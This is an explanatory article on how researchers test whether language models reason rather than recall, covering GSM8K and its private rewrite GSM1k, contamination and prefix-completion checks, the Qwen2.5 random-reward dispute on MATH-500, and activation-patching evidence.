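# Tests of whether a language model really reasons: what each one measures and whether they agree

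## Four working definitions of reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They solve many problems that a person could solve only by reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether the models work out the answers or reproduce solutions, perhaps heavily disguised, from their training text. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because research groups use the word "reasoning" for different things and so measure different things. Some groups write new problems that no model can have seen, some change the rules of a familiar task, some change only the names and numbers in a problem, and some examine the computation inside the model.

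A grade-school problem shows why the choice of definition matters. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many clips does she sell altogether? A model correctly answers 72.

The model may have stored this exact problem and its answer during training. It may have a narrow rule that fits problems of this shape and few others. For example, when a story contains the words "half as many" and ends by asking for a total, the rule might be to multiply the last number before those words by one and a half. The model may instead have a general method, which works out what quantities the story describes, how they depend on each other and which one to find. Or it may have guessed. A small change to the story can make the narrow rule and the general method give different answers. Suppose Natalia sells 20 clips in March and 48 in April, and in May sells half as many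 as in March. The total for April and May is now 58, but a model with the narrow rule still answers 72.

### Training, benchmarks and contamination

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers don't write in a procedure for word problems, so whatever the model uses to solve them comes from these adjustments. An adjustment that makes "72" more likely after the clip problem could store that one answer or improve the model's arithmetic in general. Later stages leave the same ambiguity. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, a program checks the model's final answer, and training strengthens whatever produced a correct one.

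A model may recall the answer to the clip problem from its training text. The problem comes from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. GSM8K has one part for training models and another for testing them, and the clip problem is in the training part. It is the first entry in the copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, where it appears with a worked solution. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints both the problem and the solution, so a developer who removed GSM8K from the training text could still leave the clip problem in.

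*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is exact match, which scores the final number as right or wrong. The paper uses the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon.

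Exact match is easy to score, but it discards nearly all the evidence of how the model reached its answer, so it cannot distinguish between recall, narrow rules and a general method. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct number through flawed reasoning. A model that has memorized the answers to 90 of 100 problems and can't solve the rest would also get the same score as one with a general method that slips one time in ten. The score does rule out blind guessing, which almost never produces the right whole number, though it would succeed a quarter of the time on multiple-choice questions with four options.

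Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in a model's training data, makes the trouble worse. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates from semantic duplicates, which share a test problem's logical core but word it differently, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A story about a baker who sells 48 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday is a semantic duplicate of the clip problem, but a search for matching strings of words would miss it. The paper also defines "shallow generalization" as the pattern in which training on duplicates of some problems in a benchmark raises accuracy on its other problems but not on related benchmarks. A stock of narrow rules would produce roughly this pattern.

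The amount of exposure matters as well as its kind. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen ten thousand. The first model may still have to work through the next problem in several steps, adapting as it goes, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern, even if that exact problem is new.

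Outsiders often cannot search a model's training data for benchmark questions because the developer has not published it. They then have to rely on indirect checks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes one in which researchers blank out part of a benchmark question and see whether the model restores the missing words.

### The tests and their pass conditions

Some definitions describe what reasoning is. Nwadike and colleagues treat it as a search through intermediate concepts, while Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, treat it as the use of logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. An experimenter also needs an operational definition, which states what measurement decides whether a model reasons. Four operational definitions are in common use.

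| Definition | What researchers keep fixed | What they change | Pass condition | How they read a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems | Difficulty, style and rules | The problems | Accuracy on unseen problems matches accuracy on public ones of equal difficulty | The model had memorized public problems or near copies |
| Changed rules | The procedure | A rule of the task, and with it the correct answers | Accuracy under the new rule matches accuracy under the usual one | The model's skill is tied to the usual version of the task |
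| Changed surface | The method of solution | Names, numbers, wording, irrelevant details | Accuracy holds across versions of the same problem | The model relies on surface patterns |
| Internal process | The model and the task | Internal signals, which researchers read or replace | The computation inside the model has the structure of a method for the task | The answer came from recall or from a patchwork of narrow rules |

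The terms "matches" and "holds" have to allow for chance differences between scores. If a model's true accuracy is 90 percent on two separate sets of 1,000 problems, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A gap of one or two points is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but a gap above roughly 2.6 points is hard to attribute to chance.

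**Fresh problems.** A fresh counterpart to the clip problem might be "A gardener has 90 seeds and plants 6 rows of 12. How many seeds remain?" Like the original, it takes two steps and has a small whole number as its answer (18), but a model can't solve it by recalling "72" or the rule about "half as many". One such problem proves nothing, so the test compares accuracy over hundreds of them. The new problems must be as difficult as the originals, which is hard to achieve. If they are harder, a model with a fully general method will score lower on them and look as if it had been reciting. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, therefore match their new problems to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers, and check how many problems people can solve in a fixed time.

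Passing the test is strong evidence that a model isn't recalling particular problems, but much weaker evidence that it isn't generalizing shallowly. Writers who imitate a benchmark closely enough to match its difficulty will also tend to reproduce the same few kinds of story, with the same few relations between quantities. A model with enough narrow rules to cover those kinds would do as well on the fresh problems as on the public ones.

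**Changed rules.** *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual task as a familiar task under an altered rule. It writes a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub>, which turns an input *x* into an output under conditions *w*. An ordinary test changes *x*, while a counterfactual test changes *w* from the conditions assumed in most text to different ones and keeps the general procedure the same.

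For the clip problem, *w* can be the number base. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" stands for nine. If every number in the story is in base 9, half of 48 is still 24, because both digits are even. To add 48 and 24, 8 plus 4 makes twelve, which is one nine and three units, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 plus 2 plus the carried 1 makes 7, so Natalia sells 73 clips. This is the column addition that children learn in school, except that the carry happens at nine instead of ten. A model that answers 72 has added in base 10.

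The model may have stayed in base 10 only because it missed the instruction. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, a much easier question that a model will get right only if it has understood the new rule. Here one could ask which number comes after 48, which is 50 in base 9. A model that answers 50 but still gives 72 for the clips has understood the rule and failed to apply it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that blaming even this failure on a skill tied to base 10 assumes that the two versions are about equally hard. They require only that the new conditions differ from the default, so the conditions may still appear in the training data.

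**Changed surface.** Mirzadeh and colleagues turn a problem into a template by replacing its names and numbers with variables. They then set a range for each variable and conditions that keep the problem sensible. In the template for the clip problem, a person sells an item to *x* friends in one month and half as many in the next. The answer is *x* + *x*/2, so *x* must be even for the answer to be a whole number. If *x* is 62, the answer is 93. They keep the numbers close to the original range because larger ones would test arithmetic. They can generate dozens of versions from one template and measure both the average accuracy and the spread. A wide spread is itself suspicious when every version needs the same steps.

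Changes that leave the method of solution intact are called perturbations. Some change the correct answer and others don't. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why this distinction matters. When an edit changes the meaning, a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old answer, whereas a model that reasons should adjust. When a paraphrase preserves the meaning, the reasoning model should give the same answer, but the memorizing one may get it wrong. It is therefore useful to record which wrong answer a model gives. In the version with 62 friends, an answer of 72 suggests recall, while 92 looks like an addition error. Another perturbation keeps the 48 and adds that five of the clips sold in May were blue. The answer is still 72, and a model that subtracts the five has treated that number as relevant because it appears in the problem.

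But the narrow rule from the beginning of this section is a correct method for this template, since *x* + *x*/2 is one and a half times *x*. It therefore passes every version that only swaps names and numbers. It fails only when the relation between the quantities changes, as in the story that includes March.

**Internal process.** The other tests look only at the model's inputs and outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this evidence behavioral and separates it from two kinds of internal evidence: what information the model's internal signals carry, and whether the model uses that information. The book ranks evidence about use highest.

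A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal signals. For the clip problem, they might look for the number of clips sold in May, 24, before the answer appears. Finding it would be some evidence of reasoning, but the signals can contain a number that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers trace a circuit, the subset of the model's components that carries out a task. They often do this by activation patching, in which they replace one component's signal with its signal from another run and check how the output changes.

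Suppose researchers run the clip problem with 60 friends, where the May figure is 30, and copy the component that seems to hold that figure into the run with 48. If the answer changes to 78, the model is adding the May figure to April's 48. If it changes to 90, the model is tripling the May figure, which is unusual but valid. If it stays at 72, the answer did not depend on that component, and the model might have multiplied 48 by one and a half or recalled the answer. A weakness of this definition is that someone has to decide which structures count as "a method for the task", and even a two-step problem has several.

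Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. These steps alone don't replace the internal search, because a model can recall steps as easily as answers. The model may write that half of 48 is 24 and that the sum is 72, but the worked solution on Hugging Face contains the same two steps. A chain of thought is evidence about the process only if it is faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If the written 24 is changed to 30, a model that depends on its own steps should arrive at 78.

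Research on a model's internals usually starts from its behavior. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) recommends first testing a model on carefully designed unfamiliar problems, because its errors there indicate where to look. If a model answers 72 to the March version of the clip story, researchers know fairly precisely what to search for: a component that responds to "half as many" regardless of what the half refers to.

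## GSM1k: rewriting a public test from scratch

In 2024 Scale AI, a company that sells human-written training data, paid people to write a new version of GSM8K. The original questions had been online since 2021, so nobody could tell how much of a model's high score came from having seen them in training. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the project, called the new set GSM1k and kept it private. It has 1,205 problems and cost about $180,000, including the checks on its difficulty.

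### Matching the two sets

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps. GSM8K's worked solutions mark each calculation with a tag, so a program could estimate the number of steps in each old problem by counting tags. Zhang and colleagues then requested new problems with the same mix of step counts. They banned chatbots, and they preferred human writers to templates to get a wider range of problems. After a review, a second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the checks. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, and language models do worse with large numbers, so the team discarded more problems until the sizes of the answers matched.

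To see whether people could tell the sets apart, the team showed 19 crowdworkers five problems at a time, four old and one new, and rewarded them for finding the new one. They found it in 21.83 percent of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The standard error for guessing is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,205), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the result is compatible with chance.

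Another 14 crowdworkers solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues took as a hint that the new set is slightly easier. If it is, a drop in score on GSM1k would reflect worse on the model. But the standard deviations were about one problem, and with 14 solvers a difference of 0.29 could easily be luck. Although the comparison rules out a large difference in difficulty, people could still be ten percent slower on GSM1k, and the drops in dispute are only a few points.

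The team also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on text from before GSM8K existed and so can't have seen its questions. It found almost no difference between their scores on the two sets. But the largest GPT-2 solved only 0.9 percent of GSM8K and 0.7 percent of GSM1k, and scores that low can't show whether one set is harder.

### The drops

Zhang and colleagues tested more than sixty models in the spring of 2024, showing each model five solved examples from GSM8K's training set before every question. The first version of their paper reported a largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k of 13 percentage points, which the final version revised to 8. They then repeated the experiment with solved examples from outside GSM8K and a different answer format. The table gives accuracy in percent under the standard prompt and the drop in percentage points under both prompts.

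| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
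| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost points at almost every size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored nearly the same on both tests under the standard prompt, and some did slightly better on the new problems.

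The last column shows why it is risky to read much into any single row. With the other prompt, Phi-2's drop nearly halves and Gemini 1.5 Pro's grows from half a point to 3.5 points. The pattern across families is more reliable, since Zhang and colleagues found broadly the same families affected under both prompts.

### Likelihood and memorization

A drop could come from memorized test questions or from something else. To look for memorization, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test problems. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a problem with tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and *c* characters in all, the measure is

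(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>).

Dividing by the number of characters makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently. A higher value means the text was more predictable to the model, as text from its training data usually is.

Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops. Zhang and colleagues report the strength of this relationship as 0.36, but they call it a rank correlation in one place and an r² in another. If it is a rank correlation, the models' ranking by likelihood accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in their ranking by drop. If it is an r², the correlation is 0.6. The reported p-value of 0.03 fits a rank correlation of 0.36 better, because a correlation of 0.6 across several dozen models would give a much smaller p-value.

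Either way, the correlation is some evidence that memorization contributes to the drops. It can't show that a particular model memorized the test. A model trained on many school word problems will also assign high likelihood to GSM8K questions, even if it has never seen those exact questions.

The exceptions are more informative than the correlation coefficient. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest likelihood of all the models and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops and a fairly low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded it for GSM8K's chains of reasoning without showing it the problems. The Llemma models had high likelihoods, and their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly dropped. So a little contamination need not inflate a score.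 Developers can also inflate a score without contamination, for instance by training on imitations of the benchmark or keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues for leakage more directly. It compares GSM8K with a variant that keeps the problems but redefines the arithmetic operators, which changes the solutions. A likelihood-based check flagged 21 to 78 percent of GSM8K samples across four small open models, but no samples from the variant. The paper concludes that memorization is the only remaining explanation. That seems too strong, because solutions in redefined arithmetic are unusual text, and any model should assign them low probability.

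### Inflated scores and absent ability

Phi-2 solved 50.4 percent of GSM1k, or about 607 unpublished problems. It can't have recalled those answers or guessed so many of them, so it could solve school word problems it had never seen, even though its public score was probably inflated.

A simple model of memorization shows how both can be true. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share *m* of the public problems and solves the rest with accuracy *a*, which is also its accuracy on fresh problems. Its public score is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*, and the drop is

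*m* + (1 − *m*)*a* − *a* = *m*(1 − *a*).

With Phi-2's figures, *m* is about one in eight. Out of 1,000 public problems, Phi-2 would recall 125 answers and work out 441 of the other 875, for a total of 566. It would have solved about half of the recalled ones anyway. Real memorization won't be spread this evenly, because models may store easy or frequently copied problems first. But the calculation gives an idea of scale, and it suggests that Phi-2 could have solved most of the problems it got right without recalling the answers.

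*CoEval* (2026) produced the same combination on purpose by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 200 public science questions until it answered all of them correctly. On 100 fresh questions, the model scored 74 percent, up from 53 percent before the training. The training had therefore inflated the public score and also improved performance on questions the model hadn't seen. Before training, the model already scored about 10 points higher on the public questions than on the fresh ones, so the 26-point gap after training overstates the memorization. GSM1k has no such earlier measurement for the models it tested.

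A contaminated model got some of its answers from having seen the test, but it may still be able to reason through problems it has not seen. The drop in its score from GSM8K to GSM1k is therefore evidence about contamination, while its reasoning ability should be judged by its score on GSM1k.

### Why the strongest models barely dropped

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Strong models may have learned to solve such problems in general, so that having seen GSM8K makes little difference. Or the leading developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of their training data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because they found no sign of overfitting in Mistral Large, alone among the Mistral models. It would be odd for Mistral to clean the data only for its largest model.

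That argument is reasonable but weak. In the final results, a much weaker model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, drops by only 0.9 points under the standard prompt. The formula *m*(1 − *a*) also predicts a small drop for any strong model, because such a model would have solved most of the recalled problems anyway. If Mistral Large had memorized the same share of GSM8K that the formula implies for Mistral Medium, about 14 percent, its expected drop would be 2.1 points. With a standard error of 1.4 points, the observed −0.1 doesn't rule that out. By the same formula, GPT-4o could have memorized an eighth of the test and lost less than one point.

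The lack of a drop is therefore weak evidence that the leading developers kept their data clean. The results are much better evidence of their models' ability, since GPT-4o solved 93 percent of the new problems, which it is very unlikely to have seen.

### What a matched test can't settle

Braun (2026) argues in *Excess Separability* that memorization, imperfect matching and adaptation to GSM8K's style explain a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k equally well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise treats the result as a reason for concern about exposure but does not accept that it isolates contamination from other causes. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two sets are highly similar, not identical. Counting calculation tags is a rough way to measure difficulty because two three-step problems can differ greatly in how hard they are to understand.

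Braun suggests an easy check, which is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their text alone. If it does no better than chance, the matching worked. If it succeeds, the features it relies on show how the sets differ. This would be stricter than the odd-one-out test, because a classifier can detect patterns that people miss, but Braun has only proposed it for GSM1k.

Better matching would not rule out shallow generalization either. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. In one GSM1k problem, Bernie breaks 3 guitar strings a week at $3 each, and the question is what he spends in a year. A model could solve both by multiplying all the numbers in the problem and then multiplying by 52. The instructions were to write problems almost the same as the originals but entirely unique, so this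 kind of overlap is part of the design.

### Release and later comparisons

Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k under the MIT licence, which permits free reuse, at the end of 2025, or earlier if three open models of separate origin reached 95 percent. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, retired in January 2025, lists only one open model above 95 percent, Llama 3.1 405B. Scale AI's *gsm1k* repository on Hugging Face now contains the questions and answers, apparently uploaded in early 2025, before the deadline. However, the licence field is blank, and in August 2026 Braun still described the set as not redistributable. Models trained since the upload may have seen the questions, as with any public test. Unsolved research problems offer stronger protection against leaks because nobody has the answers yet.

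GSM1k had also become too easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6 percent on the leaderboard, where people picked out the final answers by hand. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2 percent there but 82.4 percent in the paper, where a program had marked correct answers wrong if they were in an unexpected format. A model that solves 97 percent of fresh problems could gain at most 3 points from memorizing the whole public test.

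Newer work on contamination often looks for the leaked questions themselves. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a GSM8K question to four base models, which have only been pretrained, and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test questions in order, with worked solutions. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 80.1 percent of the test questions word for word with their final answers, compared with 0.8 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. This is stronger evidence of contamination than a model completing a question from its opening words, because the prompt contained no part of the reproduced question.

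Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked question as wrong, and ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2 to 17.2. The lower score doesn't measure the model's real ability, because only 19.9 percent of the questions could still be marked right. The model answered about 86 percent of those correctly, compared with 92 percent of the leaked ones. It may have memorized some of the remaining questions too, since the method only catches what a model happens to write out. Even so, this leak, one of the most blatant on record, doesn't show that the model can't do the arithmetic.

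Tests of frontier models from 2026 mostly measure recognition or adaptation, and none is as closely matched to an original test as GSM1k. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 filled in hidden parts of existing test questions much more often than hidden parts of newly generated ones. This suggests that the models had seen the older questions, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores. Qin and colleagues reran a comparison on 89 familiar programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. Both drops are larger than any in the final GSM1k results, though part of the difference may be because the alterations made the tasks harder.

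## Qwen2.5 and MATH-500: recall, training and internal evidence

GSM1k tested for recall by replacing the problems. A dispute over Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, introduced two other kinds of evidence: how a model's score changes with training, and what happens inside the model when it answers.

The dispute began when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning and tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4 percent. Random rewards still raised it by 21.4 points. Llama models gained little or got worse.

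The second result is odd because of how the training works. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each one earns a reward *r*, normally 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training method, GRPO, then works out an advantage for each answer,

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If a model writes four answers and only the first is right, the first gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If a coin toss decides each reward instead, training is as likely to push the right answer down as up.

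*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists three explanations and calls the question open. The first is that Qwen2.5 had already memorized MATH-500 and training only brought the answers out. The second is that training strengthened a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math often writes computer code as part of its reasoning, without running it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of Shao's co-authors, the share of answers with such code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent when the model was trained with spurious rewards. The third is that random rewards can help any model that is already strong enough.

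### Prefix completion

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization with prefix completion. They cut each problem after 40, 60 or 80 percent of its text, let the model continue, and counted how often it reproduced the missing words exactly. Given only the opening of one MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about 2<sup>24</sup> being a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

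The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly. The AMC and AIME are American school mathematics contests. AIME 2025 and this edition of LiveMathBench came out after Qwen2.5.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% shown | Qwen, 60% shown | Qwen, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown | Llama, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
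| AMC | 36.1 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 0 | 13.3 |
| MinervaMath | 0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Given only 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. In the same test on LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2 percent correctly and Llama 1 percent.

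The restored questions are better evidence of recall than the answers, because a model can't use mathematical skill to work out that a question about positive integers will mention 2<sup>24</sup>. Once it has reproduced the missing half of a question, however, it can work out the answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the answer was memorized too.

### Guessable endings

Some endings are much easier to guess. Here is a made-up problem in the style of the AIME, where every answer must be a whole number:

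"A bag holds 4 red marbles and 6 blue marbles. Ana then draws two marbles at random without replacement. The probability that both are red is m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m + n."

The probability is 2/15, so the answer is 17. The problem has 40 words when split at spaces, and cutting it after 80 percent leaves the last eight for the model to complete, "relatively prime positive integers. Find m + n." A model trained on a few old AIME papers can supply these words without having seen this problem. A 60 percent cut comes after "The probability that both are", so the model must also predict whether the marbles are red or blue.

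*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often such guesses triggered the test in seven open models. It flagged any completion that overlapped heavily with the true ending, even if the match wasn't exact. With 60 percent of each problem shown, the test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5 percent of the MATH-500 problems that had at most eight words left, but on only 5.5 percent of those with at least 25 left. Short endings are common in MATH-500. Showing 60 percent of each problem leaves at most eight words in 36 percent of them, and showing 80 percent does so in 73 percent.

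Anand measured the false-alarm rate on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. When the test required an exact match, it gave no false alarms with 40 or 60 percent of the problem shown, but it flagged 8.6 percent of cases with 80 percent shown. A few of the models might have seen AIME 2025 in training, but the rate was still 6.2 percent on AIME 2026, which is newer than all of them. These false alarms explain why both models in Wu's table seem to remember some of AIME 2025 in the 80 percent columns.

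Wu's main result still holds after the audit. AIME problems tend to be longer than MATH-500 problems, so a 60 percent cut leaves more text to guess, and the false-alarm rate on MATH-500 may be above zero. Llama's results give a rough estimate of that rate. Llama completed 19 of the 500 problems, some of which it may have seen, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273. Guessing can't account for most of that difference.

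Anand also checked whether the recall was specific to Qwen by counting a flag only if models from other families typically did badly on the same ending. At the 60 percent cut, this reduced the share of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6 to 11.4 percent. The share was similar at the other two cuts, and it never exceeded 3.4 percent for the models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

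Two of those other models give reason to doubt a clean result. DeepSeek made them by further training Qwen2.5-Math models on answers written by its own reasoning model, R1, a process known as distillation. One started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 54.6 percent of MATH-500 in Wu's test, yet the distilled model showed almost no recall. It may have lost the exact wording while keeping some benefit from having seen the problems, though Anand didn't test for that benefit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They deliberately trained models on test questions, and a short round of later reinforcement learning made the contamination harder to detect, while the inflated scores largely remained.

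### Random rewards on new arithmetic

Either contamination or general strength in mathematics could explain why random rewards helped Qwen. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions. The expressions combine whole numbers from 0 to 100, with their fractions, squares and cubes, in 1 to 20 steps. If Qwen's strength in mathematics explains the gain, random rewards should also improve its results on these expressions.

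The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would rarely earn a reward for an exact match. For the runs with correct rewards, Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If the model's answer is *a* and the true answer is *b*, the reward is

*r* = 1 − 0.5 min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 200, an answer of 200.1 earns about 0.95 and an answer of 210 earns 0.475.

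Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step expressions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended up above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable. The model made small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to learning the answer format, and these gains faded at ten steps. With inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, performance quickly collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never passed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

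Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical strength. Their experiment shows that random rewards don't help Qwen on every kind of mathematics. But the RandomCalculation problems are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as being newer. Long decimal arithmetic is an unusual task, and few of the model's first attempts will be exactly right. Even if the model had never seen a MATH-500 question, training with random rewards might strengthen good habits it already has on familiar kinds of problem, and do little on these, where it has few such habits.

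Wu and colleagues' own replication on MATH-500 points to another cause. The training runs wrapped each question in a chat template, formatting that marks the turns of a conversation. The base model had not learned to use this formatting and did much better without it. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the template. They take this as a sign of recall, but the result would be the same if the template had interfered with the model's reasoning.

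### Gains with nothing to recall

In later experiments, random rewards raised scores even when the model could not have recalled the test problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained copies of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its development. They trained and tested the copies on computer-generated story problems in the style of GSM8K. One copy, saved shortly after the developers had added selected, task-focused data to the training, started at 13.5 percent. Random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, four of which finished between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The effect varied widely, and among the other copies from the same stage, only two gained more than ten points and the average change was sometimes negative.

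In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random strings of tokens, so there was no problem to solve or remember. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, the score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real test problems. When they replaced the instruction too, no run scored above 23 percent. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They acknowledge that the models may only have learned to produce answers they could already work out more reliably, but that would still be a gain without contamination.

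In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains in other model families too. A Llama model distilled from R1 improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 training steps, before training became unstable. This is weaker evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues say both the original Llama and R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

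Wu and colleagues had suggested that memorized answers emerge because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token at 0.5 can't rise above 0.6. A token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never restricts its rise. Updates from random rewards might therefore gradually favour tokens that are already likely, including those in memorized answers. But when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and the model often improved without it. Clipping is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

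### The Anchor-Adapter circuit

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that researchers often treat as the model's store of facts. Yan and colleagues compared the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards. They called a problem "leaked" if the original got it wrong and the trained version got it right, and "stable" if both got it right.

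They then used activation patching, which copies the trained model's signal at one layer into the original model, to see whether the original would answer correctly. Patching the MLPs restored more correct answers than patching attention. The effect stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, patching restored very few correct answers at any layer.

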